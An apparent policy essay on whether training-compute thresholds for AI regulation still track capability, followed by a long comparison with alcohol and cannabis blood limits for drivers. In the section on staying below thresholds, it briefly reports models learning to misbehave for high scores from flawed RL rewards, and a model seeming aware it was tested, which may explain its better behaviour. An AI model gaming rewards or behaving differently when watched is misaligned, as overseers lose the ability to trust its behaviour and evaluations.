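If the compute needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of six each year since President Biden's 2023 executive order, it has fallen by a factor of 216 in three years. A developer would now need only about 5 × 10^23 operations to build what they could have built with 10^26 in 2023.

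These calculations assume that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute, to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. One was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency by only 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP but fourfold in a run of 10^25.

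If most improvements are like this, developers with little compute will catch up more slowly than the table suggests. This is less reassuring about companies that could afford a run of 10^26 operations but no longer need one, since they can still work at a scale where the new methods help. *The Closing Window* also says that if efficiency keeps improving, developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small for governments to monitor. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough, regulating compute would probably become infeasible.

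### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pre-training, for instance by teaching it to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were early examples of such "reasoning models".

Figures Kaplan published in December 2026 show how large the effect can be. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports several models' pre-training losses and their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks using the method of Ho and colleagues.

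| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, models with almost identical losses differ by 10 to 22 points in capability. GPT-4.5 had a better pre-trained base than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a rule based only on pre-training quality would have applied to GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Losses can't be compared between the two companies because they measure loss on different text, and Anthropic tested its own models under different conditions from OpenAI's.

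Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, as California does, only partly solves this problem. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that training a model to benefit from longer reasoning can take very little extra data and compute. In that case, the model can become much more capable while its total training compute hardly changes.

There is some industry-wide evidence of the effect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived and companies turned to reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues found a similar change at the same date. But on simulated data with no acceleration, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, so the timing is only suggestive.

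### More computation at the time of use

A model can also do better on a hard problem if its user lets it reason for longer, or lets it try many times and keeps the best answer. In an illustration from *Beyond Training*, a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away takes only 10^24 in one that uses enough extra computation when answering. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests approximating capability by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in inference compute would exactly offset a hundredfold cut in training compute. The tradeoff will vary across real tasks, and trying many times helps most when the user can easily tell which answer is right.

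The extra computation is fairly small for someone with a single dangerous task in mind. A model with 400 billion parameters performs about 8 × 10^16 operations to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning. Ten thousand such attempts would take 8 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of 10^26. A well-funded attacker could use that much computation on one task, though no company would use it on every customer's question.

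In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned early on that new AI laws assumed models would become more capable through larger pre-training runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. That warning has held up well. Caputo also cited signs that pre-training "may be hitting a wall", which looks doubtful now that OpenAI's pre-training loss has begun to fall faster.

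### Distillation, data and specialised models

Distillation can put a small "student" model below a threshold that its stronger "teacher" exceeds. Suppose a company spends 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP on a teacher with 400 billion parameters and then has it write 5 trillion tokens of text, which takes another 4 × 10^24. Training a student with 40 billion parameters on that text takes:

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

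Even counting the compute used to write the text, the student model took 5.2 × 10^24 floating-point operations, about half the EU's threshold. Training the teacher model took about seven times as much. Recital 111 of the AI Act covers the compute used to write the text but does not mention the compute used to train the teacher.

Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because compute spent elsewhere might distort the result. Their sixfold figure therefore excludes any further reduction in compute that a developer can get by training a model to learn from a stronger one. Somebody still has to train the stronger model first, so distillation does more to spread a capability than to create a new one. This distinction matters less to a regulator worried about how many people can obtain the capability.

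Better data can also improve a model without more compute. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from the AI company Cohere, cites research showing that removing duplicates and poor examples from the training text helps. The estimate from Ho and colleagues probably includes much of the gain from better data, since they count any reduction in the compute needed for a given capability as algorithmic progress. The choice of data also affects which skills a model learns. Two models with the same training compute could differ greatly in their knowledge of virology if one developer had removed the relevant papers.

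Small specialised models are the hardest case for a general compute threshold. A model of proteins or DNA can help someone make a weapon even if neither its training compute nor its general ability stands out. The biology company EvolutionaryScale used about 10^24 operations to train ESM3, a protein model it announced in 2024. That was ten times the separate threshold for biological models in Biden's executive order, but a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. California and New York have no lower threshold for biological models. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and would leave these models partly to other regulations.

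### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the year's Claude models had each taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many of them had used considerably fewer. Both had co-written a 2020 paper on scaling laws for language models, which helped make compute look like a sensible thing to regulate.

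Neither gave a total for any individual model. Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's LessWrong thread, points out that "most" is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov had earlier guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, and now thinks that several of them were probably below 10^26. If so, the guess was at least three times too high for those models. Outsiders whose estimates can be off by a factor of three can't reliably tell whether a model is above a threshold.

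机器之心 reports that Kaplan attributed the low totals to algorithmic progress, which had contributed more than compute to recent gains in capability. Kaplan also thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26, even with no limit on the pace of its research. But Kaplan still thinks compute matters, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company's total supply of compute may therefore be a better guide to what it can achieve than the amount used for any one model.

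### Hooker's critique, two years later

Sara Hooker, then head of the research group Cohere For AI, published an essay against compute thresholds in July 2024. According to Cohere's summary, she argued that compute is only one of many factors in capability, that capability is only one of many factors in risk, and that a fixed threshold would give developers a reason to game it. Heim and Koessler replied that the essay raised some relevant challenges but lacked nuance about the purpose of compute thresholds and described the existing rules inaccurately.

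Hooker's argument about methods has held up best. The essay predates both the Claude disclosures and the gains that o1 and o3 made from reinforcement learning. Hooker also expected thresholds to go out of date quickly. California's law had been in force for less than a year when Kaplan revealed that most of a leading company's new models fell below the law's threshold.

The evidence that small models beat large ones was weaker. Cohere gave the example of Llama-3 8B outperforming Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. The difference in training compute was only about fivefold, because Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, that comes to about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama still beat a model trained with more compute, but it came out seven months later, and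 ordinary progress in data and algorithms could explain a good part of its advantage.

Cohere also cited research suggesting that more compute does not always bring more capability. That is true of particular tasks and poorly trained models, but *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that the relationship has stayed strong at the frontier. Cohere also complained in the primer that probably no existing model met the thresholds, but nine months later Kumar and Manning counted about 30 models above 10^25.

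Heim and Koessler's main defence of a compute threshold is that it is only a filter. This is a good response to the complaint that many models above the threshold are harmless, but it does little to address dangerous models below it. The causes of drift described above mostly increase the number of those dangerous models.

### Do the largest runs still get there first?

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept that existing capabilities take less and less compute to reproduce and still argue that new ones appear first in the largest training runs. A company with a great deal of compute can use the latest algorithms too, and it will usually get more from them than a smaller rival. On this view, a regulator who watches the largest runs will see most new dangers before others can reproduce them with less compute. Later models with the same capabilities may eventually fall below a fixed threshold,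 but governments will have had some warning.

The evidence on scale-dependent algorithms supports this argument, and Claude Mythos Preview may too. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, and it was unusually good at hacking. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain the jump in capability. Forecasting AI Futures, in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, also thinks more compute probably played a part, but quotes Anthropic's statement that the gains it could identify came from "human research, not AI assistance". The two explanations are compatible, because Anthropic was ruling out help from earlier AI models. Its researchers could have made a discovery and also used a larger training run.

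The December disclosures weaken the argument because some models that advanced the frontier used fewer than 10^26 operations, so a regulator who waited for runs above that level would have missed them. If David Sacks was right that other leading models used around 10^27, companies at the frontier also differ by about tenfold or more in the compute they need. A ranking by compute would then put some less capable models above more capable ones from the same year.

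The disclosures do not show that the largest runs have lost their advantage. Mythos and Fable may be above 10^26, and Nesov expects Anthropic's next large pre-training run to take about 1.5 × 10^27. A company would probably not pay for that if it expected the same result from a tenth of the compute. Neither Kaplan nor McCandlish said that any frontier model had used less than 10^25, so the EU's threshold may still cover all of them. The argument that large runs reach new capabilities first therefore supports a low threshold, or one that moves with the frontier, better than it supports a fixed threshold of 10^26.

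### Staying below a threshold

A developer may be able to avoid a threshold with little loss of capability. By the average estimate from Ho and colleagues, cutting a planned run from 1.2 × 10^26 to just under 10^26 would lose about 0.03 units of capability, or roughly three weeks of progress at the frontier. Heim and Koessler are right that cutting compute produces a weaker model if everything else stays the same, but a developer trying to stay under a legal threshold would have a strong incentive to make up the difference, and could do so with cleaner data, a more efficient design or more computation when the model is used.

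Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an article for the law firm Fenwick, describes other ways a company could avoid a compute threshold. It could train a powerful teacher model, never offer it in the EU, and sell only a distilled student model there. It could also combine several models. In one experiment, researchers connected six openly available language models so that each could build on the others' answers, and the combination beat GPT-4o on a test of following instructions. Each of the six was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and Harned thought it unclear how a threshold would apply to the combination. The EU's power of designation gives it some protection against these strategies.

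A badly designed limit might also push developers towards riskier methods. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's concern that a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller base models. Kaplan was discussing a limit on loss, but a compute threshold that counted only pre-training would create the same incentive. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in one environment's rewards can teach a model to misbehave to get high scores.

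Kaplan offered some early evidence that stronger base models behave better. In automated tests of four Claude models given the same later training, scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest base model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had the strongest. But Fable also seemed the most aware that it was being tested, which may partly explain its better behaviour.

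The Claude figures are not evidence that Anthropic avoided the threshold on purpose. Efficient training saves money with or without a law, and Anthropic had spent six months asking Congress for a threshold ten times lower than California's. Cohere and Harned treat deliberate avoidance as a possibility, and Harned names no company that has tried it. An unusually large number of models just below 10^26 would be one sign of it. Outsiders can't check for this without training-compute totals, which California does not require developers to publish.

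## Why does a blood limit work better for alcohol than for cannabis?

A driver's blood alcohol level follows the amount of alcohol in the brain fairly closely, and the risk of a crash climbs steeply as the level rises. Neither is true of THC, the main intoxicating compound in cannabis. Its concentration in the blood can fall by 90% while a driver is still impaired, and in regular users it can stay above a legal limit for days after the effects have worn off. Researchers know this because they have compared blood concentrations with people's driving and crashes. Nobody has been able to compare training compute with harm from AI models in the same way.

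### How the body handles alcohol

Alcohol mixes with water, so after a drink it passes from the stomach and gut into the blood, and then into the water throughout the body, including the brain. The concentration in the blood usually peaks within about an hour of the last drink. The liver then removes alcohol at a nearly constant rate, lowering the concentration by roughly 0.015 percentage points an hour. A person at 0.08%, which means 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood, takes a little over five hours to return to zero.

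Because of this steady decline, if police take a sample two hours after a crash and find 0.07%, a toxicologist can estimate that the driver was at about 0.10% when the crash happened, provided the body had already absorbed all the alcohol by then. Police can also avoid most of the delay by testing breath, because alcohol passes from the blood into the air in the lungs in a roughly fixed ratio. The most influential early study of drink-driving used a breath-testing instrument based on the assumption that blood holds 2,100 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath.

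### Alcohol and the risk of a crash

Robert Borkenstein of Indiana University led that study in Grand Rapids, Michigan, between July 1962 and June 1963. Allsop (1966) described and reanalysed it in *Alcohol and Road Accidents* for the British government's Road Research Laboratory. Borkenstein's team tried to interview and breath-test all 9,353 drivers in accidents that the police attended, but missed 2,764 of them. For comparison, the team picked 2,000 earlier accidents at random from the city's records, went to each site at the same hour and on the same day of the week, and stopped four passing drivers. Without this matching, the team might have attributed the dangers of driving late on a Saturday night to alcohol.

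The risk of an accident was significantly higher at 0.08% and above than in drivers with almost no alcohol in their blood. Evidence published by the Canadian parliamentary site openparliament.ca gives the study's estimates of how much more likely drinking drivers were to cause an accident:

| Blood alcohol | Risk compared with control drivers |
|---|---|
| 0.06% | About 2 times |
| 0.08% | About 3 times |
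| 0.10% | About 7 times |
| 0.15% | About 25 times |

Once Allsop allowed for people's drinking habits, accident risk seemed to rise steadily from the lowest alcohol levels, though the statistical evidence was weak. Without that adjustment, drivers below 0.04% appeared less often in the accident group than among the controls, which made a small drink look harmless. That comparison was misleading because frequent drinkers had fewer accidents than people who drank rarely or never, and the low-alcohol and sober groups contained different mixes of these people.

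Later studies confirmed that risk rises with alcohol and accelerates at high levels. *Crash Risk of Alcohol Involved Driving* covers 2,871 crashes in Long Beach, California, and Fort Lauderdale, Florida, with two control drivers for each driver who crashed. After adjusting for age, sex and other differences, and for drivers who fled or refused a test, the researchers found a significant increase in risk from 0.04%. *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* used a similar design in Virginia Beach, with more than 3,000 drivers who had crashed and 6,000 who had not. According to the US road-safety agency NHTSA, drivers at 0.15% in that study had 12 times the risk of sober drivers. That is about half the Grand Rapids figure.

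With relative risks this large, it is reasonable to blame alcohol for most of these drivers' crashes. If a blood alcohol level of 0.08% triples the risk of crashing, two in three crashes among drivers at that level would not have happened had they been sober. If it multiplies the risk by 12, the share is 11 in 12.

### From evidence of drunkenness to an offence

Lawmakers at first treated blood alcohol mainly as evidence. Under a 1939 Indiana law, a court could presume that a driver at 0.15% or more was under the influence, and the driver could try to prove otherwise, much as an AI company can now try to rebut the EU's presumption about its model. Norway had already gone further in 1936 with a per se limit, which made it an offence simply to drive above 0.05%. Britain adopted a per se limit of 0.08% in 1967, the level at which the Grand Rapids team had found a significant increase in accidents.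 In the United States, 31 states still had a per se limit of 0.10% at the end of September 1999 (Zador, Krawchuk and Voas, 2000), but by 2005 every state had a limit of 0.08%.

Crash data alone can't determine where the limit should be. Risk is already higher than normal at 0.05%, and a legislature has to decide how much extra risk justifies a criminal penalty.

Most studies of lowering the limit from 0.08% to 0.05% have found fewer alcohol-related deaths afterwards. Utah became the first American state to make this change, at the end of 2018. Its rate of fatal crashes in 2019 was about 20% lower than in 2016, compared with a fall of about 6% in the rest of the country. Scotland made the same change in 2014, but crashes there did not fall compared with England and Wales, which kept the higher limit. A lower limit probably needs publicity and more breath tests to have much effect, because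 drivers have to believe the police will enforce it.

### Why THC behaves differently

THC dissolves in fat rather than water. When someone smokes cannabis, THC enters the blood through the lungs within minutes and then moves quickly into the brain and fatty tissue. Fitzgerald, Umlauf and colleagues (2023) report in *Driving Under the Influence of Cannabis* that the blood concentration falls by about 90% in the first hour. Most of the drug is still in the body then, including some in the brain.

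Brands, Zaweel and colleagues (2026), in *Potency-related effects of smoked cannabis on simulated driving performance*, followed this decline in 35 people in Toronto. On four separate days, each person smoked a placebo or cannabis containing about 6%, 12.5% or 22% THC. These were the average concentrations in nanograms (billionths of a gram) of THC per millilitre of blood:

| Minutes after smoking | 6% THC | 12.5% THC | 22% THC |
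|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.1 | 19.7 | 30.3 |
| 30 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 9.1 |
| 60 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| 90 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 120 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 180 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The participants drove a simulator 30 and 90 minutes after smoking. The strongest cannabis increased weaving, measured as the standard deviation of the car's position in its lane, by about 4 centimetres compared with the placebo. This was close to the 4.3 centimetres that an earlier study had measured in drivers at 0.08% alcohol. The effect was similar on both drives, although the average THC concentration fell by more than half between them, to below Washington state's limit of 5 ng/mL.

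The effects of smoked cannabis typically last three to five hours, and those of eaten cannabis up to eight. Police often need several hours to get a blood sample after stopping a driver. Suppose a driver smokes the strongest cannabis and police stop the car half an hour later, when the driver's blood THC is 9 ng/mL. If the driver gives blood two and a half hours after the stop, and their THC follows the average in the table, the laboratory will find 1.2 ng/mL. Researchers at NIDA, the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, and the University of Iowa measured people's THC before, during and after a simulated drive, and found that concentrations high enough to affect driving had fallen below common legal limits within a few hours.

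A toxicologist can't correct for the delay as easily as with alcohol, because THC levels vary so much from person to person. In the Toronto study, the standard deviation at each measurement time was about as large as the average.

Regular users, by contrast, can still have THC in their blood days after they last used cannabis, because it builds up in their fat and seeps back into the blood over days or weeks. Fitzgerald, Umlauf and colleagues (2025), in *Per Se Driving Under the Influence of Cannabis Statutes and Blood Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol*, asked 190 users to stop for at least 48 hours and then tested their blood. The participants reported typically going three days without cannabis. Even so, 43% had detectable THC, 24% were at or above 2 ng/mL and 5.3% were at or above 5 ng/mL. At each of these three cutoffs, participants who met it drove a simulator about as well as those who fell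 below it. One woman had 16.2 ng/mL, more than three times Washington's limit, and drove slightly better than average.

Although some participants might have smoked cannabis that morning and lied about it, THC levels in those who received a placebo had hardly changed five hours after they smoked it. After a recent dose, the levels would have been falling quickly. Other researchers have found similar levels in people under supervision. In one detoxification unit, a patient's THC level stayed above 5 ng/mL for five days.

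Comparing users only with each other can't show whether regular use has made them all worse drivers. Zakala, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Driving by frequent cannabis users ‘the morning after’ last use*, therefore compared 65 frequent users with 65 people who had not used cannabis for at least a month. The users had smoked 12 to 15 hours earlier and still averaged 2.8 ng/mL, though half were at or below 1.2. They drove no worse than the comparison group. Earlier studies had mixed results on lasting effects, and one found that people above 2 or 5 ng/mL were worse at following another car. Any effect after a night's sleep seems to be small or limited to some users and tasks.

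Because of tolerance, the same concentration of THC may also affect an experienced user less than a beginner. Iain McGregor, quoted in the University of Sydney's *THC in blood and saliva are poor measures of cannabis impairment* (2021), says that, at the extremes, a beginner who eats a large dose can be completely unfit to drive with very little THC in the blood, while an experienced smoker can have a great deal and show hardly any impairment. But experiments on tolerance have had mixed results. In one, regular users drove worse after smoking than occasional users did, so the law can't assume that regular users are safe.

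### Does the concentration predict impairment?

Arkell, Spindle and colleagues tested common legal limits for cannabis in *The failings of per se limits to detect cannabis-induced driving impairment* (2021). Fourteen infrequent users inhaled vaporised cannabis on two occasions and a placebo on another, then drove a simulator after 30 minutes and again after three and a half hours. The researchers counted people as impaired if they weaved at least 2 centimetres more than after the placebo. A blood alcohol level of 0.05% adds about 2.4 centimetres of weaving.

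At 30 minutes, everyone who had taken THC was over the limits, but 46% did not meet the criterion for impairment. The limits therefore had a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of zero and a positive predictive value of 54%. Three hours later, 57% of participants were impaired, although the median blood concentration had fallen to 1.0 ng/mL. A limit of 5 ng/mL would have missed most of the impaired participants. These percentages are rough because there were only 14 participants, and a driver's weaving varies somewhat from one drive to the next even without drugs. But the limits flagged unimpaired people and later missed impaired ones in the same group on the same day, so it is hard to see how a different number could solve the problem.

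*Are blood and oral fluid Δ9-tetrahydrocannabinol (THC) and metabolite concentrations related to impairment?* (McCartney, Arkell and colleagues, 2021) combined 822 measurements of driving and related skills from 28 publications. Among mostly occasional users, higher blood THC was associated with worse performance, but the correlation was only −0.10 after inhaling cannabis and −0.08 after eating it. A correlation of −0.10 accounts for about 1% of the variation in performance. THC in saliva correlated somewhat more strongly, at −0.36. The strongest correlation, −0.43, was for carboxy-THC, a breakdown product that isn't intoxicating. Among people who used cannabis at least weekly, there was no significant relationship, though there was less data on this group.

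In the largest trial, Marcotte, Umlauf and colleagues (2022, *Driving Performance and Cannabis Users’ Perception of Safety*) randomly gave 191 regular cannabis users in San Diego cigarettes with 5.9% THC, 13.4% THC or almost none, and told them to smoke as they would at home to get high. Driving was clearly worse after THC at 30 and 90 minutes, and back to normal on average at four and a half hours. The researchers classed 46% of the THC group as impaired at 30 minutes, using a cut-off that also put the worst 15% of the placebo group in that category. Within the THC group, however, blood concentration had almost no correlation with driving performance (0.025). Fitzgerald and colleagues also checked saliva and breath at several times, and found no relationship between those measurements and driving either.

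Telling participants to smoke as usual probably made a correlation harder to find. People who need more THC to get high will smoke more of it, so everyone may end up about equally intoxicated at very different concentrations. The heaviest users in the trial had a median of 60.5 ng/mL just after smoking, compared with 11.8 for the lightest users, yet the two groups felt about equally high and drove about equally badly. Many people also use cannabis this way before they drive, so the same problem applies to a legal limit.

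Brands and colleagues found that each extra 10 ng/mL of THC went with about 2.4 centimetres more weaving, the same as the effect of 0.05% alcohol. Part of this relationship may reflect only the difference between smoking cannabis and smoking a placebo, since some of the correlations disappeared when the researchers controlled for which cigarette each person had smoked. The study also compared each participant's own results on different days. THC may be a fair guide to whether one person is more impaired on one day than another, but a court has to apply the same limit to everybody. Training compute has a similar weakness when regulators use it to compare models from different families.

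### Evidence from arrested drivers

People in laboratories may behave differently from people on the road. *An Evaluation of Data from Drivers Arrested for Driving Under the Influence* (Logan, Kacinko and Beirness, 2016), a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, examined the records of 602 drivers whom American police had arrested for impaired driving and whose blood contained THC but no other drug. The comparison group was 349 people with no drugs in their system. Only 6% of the arrested drivers could walk a line and turn without mistakes, compared with 56% of the drug-free group.

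The amount of THC made little difference, though. Drivers above 5 ng/mL did no worse than those below it at walking a line or standing on one leg. They did miss more often when they tried to touch a finger to their nose. The report also gives results for 1,117 other arrested drivers who had used cannabis but no alcohol or other drugs:

| Possible limit | Share of these drivers at or above it |
|---|---|
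| 1 ng/mL | 91% |
| 2 ng/mL | 79% |
| 5 ng/mL | 49% |

A limit of 5 ng/mL would have missed about half of the people whom the police had arrested for impaired driving. A limit of 1 ng/mL would have caught 80% of the impaired drivers in the group with full test records, but also about 30% of people who showed no impairment. The study concluded that science could not support any particular limit for THC.

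The study judged impairment by exercises that police gave drivers, rather than by how they drove. The blood samples were also taken after arrest, so many drivers must have had more THC in their blood while driving. That is a good reason not to conclude that low concentrations caused the impairment, but it doesn't help prosecutors, who also have to rely on samples taken after arrest.

*The relationship between clinical impairment and blood drug concentration* (Hjelmeland, Middelkoop and colleagues, 2024) allows a comparison between drugs. It uses records of 15,514 drivers whom Norwegian police apprehended over nine years, each with a single drug in the blood. All the drivers had the same kind of clinical examination for impairment.

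| Drug | Impaired at the lowest concentrations | Impaired at the highest concentrations | Correlation with degree of impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 60% | 97% | 0.55 |
| Benzodiazepines | 38% | 76% | 0.38 |
| THC | 41% | 55% | 0.10 |
| Amphetamines | 43% | 58% | 0.08 |

Benzodiazepines, which are sedatives such as diazepam, are much closer to alcohol than to THC, but amphetamines are as poorly suited to a concentration limit as cannabis. Such a limit may therefore work fairly well for some drugs, and a legislature that adopts limits for 20 drugs at once will probably get some that are useful and some that are nearly useless.

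Even for alcohol, the correlation between blood concentration and impairment is far from perfect, and the drivers in each category of impairment had a wide range of concentrations. The 0.08% limit is based on the large average increase in crashes, not on every driver at that level being visibly drunk. For cannabis, the average increase is much smaller.

### Cannabis and the risk of a crash

In the Virginia Beach study, drivers with THC in their blood or saliva had 25% higher odds of a crash than other drivers, but the difference practically disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other differences between the groups. Other estimates are higher. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite overall crash odds of 1.32 times normal for cannabis, and fatal crash odds of 13 times normal for a driver at 0.08% alcohol. In *Interaction of marijuana and alcohol on fatal motor vehicle crash risk*,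 the odds of a fatal crash were 1.8 times normal for cannabis alone and 58 times normal for alcohol alone at 0.08% or more, a group that includes very drunk drivers. For both together, they were 103 times normal.

If cannabis raises the risk of a crash by 32%, it causes about a quarter of the crashes among drivers who test positive for it. By the Grand Rapids estimate, alcohol causes two-thirds of the crashes among drivers at 0.08%.

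These studies may underestimate the danger of driving while high. They usually count a driver as exposed to cannabis if a test finds THC, but some of those drivers last smoked days earlier. Grouping them with drivers who have just smoked lowers the average risk. Because THC is a weak proxy for impairment, it is hard to measure the danger that a limit is supposed to control.

This problem should be smaller in a study that looked only at high concentrations. Brands and colleagues cite recent reviews that support a stronger effect at higher levels. But a Canadian study of drivers in crashes found no statistically significant increase in risk even above 5 ng/mL, although it did find an increase for alcohol, alone or with cannabis.

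### How lawmakers chose their numbers

Existing limits for THC differ because lawmakers have wanted them to do different things.

| Place | THC limit in blood | What it aims at |
|---|---|---|
| Washington and Colorado | 5 ng/mL | Impairment |
| Norway | 1.3 ng/mL, with heavier penalties at higher levels | Impairment comparable to 0.02% alcohol |
| Britain | 2 ng/mL | Any deliberate use |
| Spain | Any detectable amount | Any use |

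Washington and Colorado adopted their limits around the time they legalised recreational cannabis. They could hardly ban driving with any trace of a legal drug that stays in the blood for weeks, so they looked for a level that would indicate impairment. Colorado's limit is less decisive, because a jury may infer impairment from it but does not have to. Fitzgerald and colleagues count six American states with a numerical limit and another 12 that allow no THC at all.

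*Cognition and motor control as a function of Delta9-THC concentration in serum* (Ramaekers and colleagues, 2006) provided the main scientific support for such limits. The researchers gave 20 recreational users two doses of THC and a placebo, and tested their tracking, self-control and planning for up to six hours. The size of the impairment was only weakly related to THC concentration, so the researchers looked at how often people performed worse than normal at each range of concentrations. Between 5 and 10 ng/mL in serum, the liquid part of the blood, 75–90% of the results showed impairment, and above 30 ng/mL all of them did. The researchers proposed a limit between 2 and 5 ng/mL in serum.

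Serum contains more THC than whole blood. This range is equivalent to about 1.4 to 3.6 ng/mL in whole blood, using Arkell and colleagues' conversion. Washington's limit is above that range, and Norway's is slightly below it.

But Ramaekers and colleagues took every measurement within six hours of smoking, and some drivers over the limit have not smoked for days. Consider a hypothetical group of 100 people who drive within an hour of smoking and 900 regular users who last smoked about three days ago. If the regular users resemble the San Diego volunteers, a limit of 2 ng/mL would flag 216 of them, along with at most 100 of the recent smokers. At least two-thirds of the people over the limit would have no measurable impairment. Police can reduce that share by testing only people who drive badly, but Australian police test drivers' saliva at random.

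Norway tried to put other drugs on the same scale as alcohol. It cut its alcohol limit from 0.05% to 0.02% in 2001, and in 2012 it introduced limits for 20 other drugs. According to *Roadside opioid testing of drivers using oral fluid*, each basic limit is meant to match the impairment expected at 0.02% alcohol, with higher thresholds for 0.05% and 0.12%. For morphine, the three thresholds are 9, 24 and 61 ng/mL. *Analysis of the Prevalence of Alcohol and Psychoactive Substances Among Drivers* gives a basic limit of 1.3 ng/mL for THC and a threshold of 9.3 ng/mL for the heaviest penalties.

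Norway's scheme is the most principled of these, but for THC it assumes a relationship that is weak in Norway's own data. If 9.3 ng/mL of THC were equivalent to 0.12% alcohol, the share of impaired drivers should rise steeply between the lowest and highest concentrations, as it does for alcohol, but it rises only from 41% to 55%. A heavier penalty for a higher THC concentration is therefore hard to justify as a penalty for worse driving.

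Britain reserves its very low limits for illegal drugs, while its limits for most medicines are meant to reflect the risk to road safety. Among opioids, for example, the limit is 5 ng/mL for 6-monoacetylmorphine, which the body makes from heroin, and 80 ng/mL for morphine, which doctors prescribe. The morphine limit is higher than Norway's threshold for its most serious morphine cases.

The British limit for cannabis is meant to detect recent drug use rather than impairment, so the weak correlation between THC and impairment doesn't count against it. But in San Diego, about a quarter of the users were still at or above 2 ng/mL after two days or more without cannabis. For such regular users, the British limit would amount to a ban on driving, no matter how long they waited after smoking on a particular day. A government that wants to discourage illegal drug use may accept that result, but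 road safety alone doesn't justify it.

### Are the limits worth having anyway?

A limit makes cases easier to prove. As Logan and colleagues acknowledge, it also shows the public that the government takes drug-driving seriously. But quicker convictions are an advantage only if they are usually correct, and some of the time saved in court is lost when the defence disputes the laboratory's measurement and both sides need experts.

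A limit could also do good by deterring people, even if it sorted individual drivers badly, but only if behaving more safely helps them stay under it. This is true of alcohol, because someone who drinks less or waits longer will have a lower concentration and can check it with a cheap breath tester. Waiting also helps occasional cannabis users stay under a limit, since the THC will be nearly gone after a few hours. But some regular users will be over a low limit whether they smoked an hour ago or two days ago, so the limit gives them no reason to wait before driving, even though waiting would make them safer.

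Drivers need a rule like this because they judge their own condition poorly. In the trial by Marcotte and colleagues, 48% of those who had smoked THC were willing to drive after 30 minutes and 69% after 90 minutes, although their driving had not improved. In the University of Sydney article, Thomas Arkell advises waiting between three and ten hours, depending on the dose and whether the person smoked or ate the cannabis. Drivers can follow that advice without knowing anything about blood concentrations, but the police can't easily check whether they have.

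There is little evidence that drug limits have reduced road deaths. Comparisons between American states that adopted them and states that did not have found no clear benefit. Several countries have greatly reduced drink-driving. But in some places police and hospitals now find drugs in more drivers than before, despite legal limits or bans. Some of that increase may come from more testing or from legalisation, and it might have been larger without the limits. We can't tell from Washington and Colorado whether the limits work, because both states changed their driving laws and legalised cannabis at nearly the same time.

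## How accurate are behavioural tests of impairment?

Police officers can tell fairly well from a driver's behaviour whether the driver is over the alcohol limit, but they do much worse with cannabis. In a 2023 trial, specially trained officers judged 81% of people who had smoked cannabis to be impaired, but also 49% of those who had smoked a placebo. One reason is that researchers designed the main roadside tests to predict blood alcohol and never showed that people who fail them drive badly. Even if a THC limit is a poor proxy for impairment, relying on officers' tests instead won't necessarily lead to better decisions.

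### The tests and how officers score them

American police use three standardised field sobriety tests and score each by counting "clues", which are mistakes or physical signs. In the horizontal gaze nystagmus test, the officer moves a pen or finger sideways while the driver follows it with their eyes. Alcohol makes the eyes jerk involuntarily as they turn to the side. The officer checks each eye for three clues: whether it fails to follow smoothly, whether it jerks when turned as far as it will go, and whether the jerking starts before it has turned 45 degrees. Four or more clues, out of a possible six, suggest a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08%.

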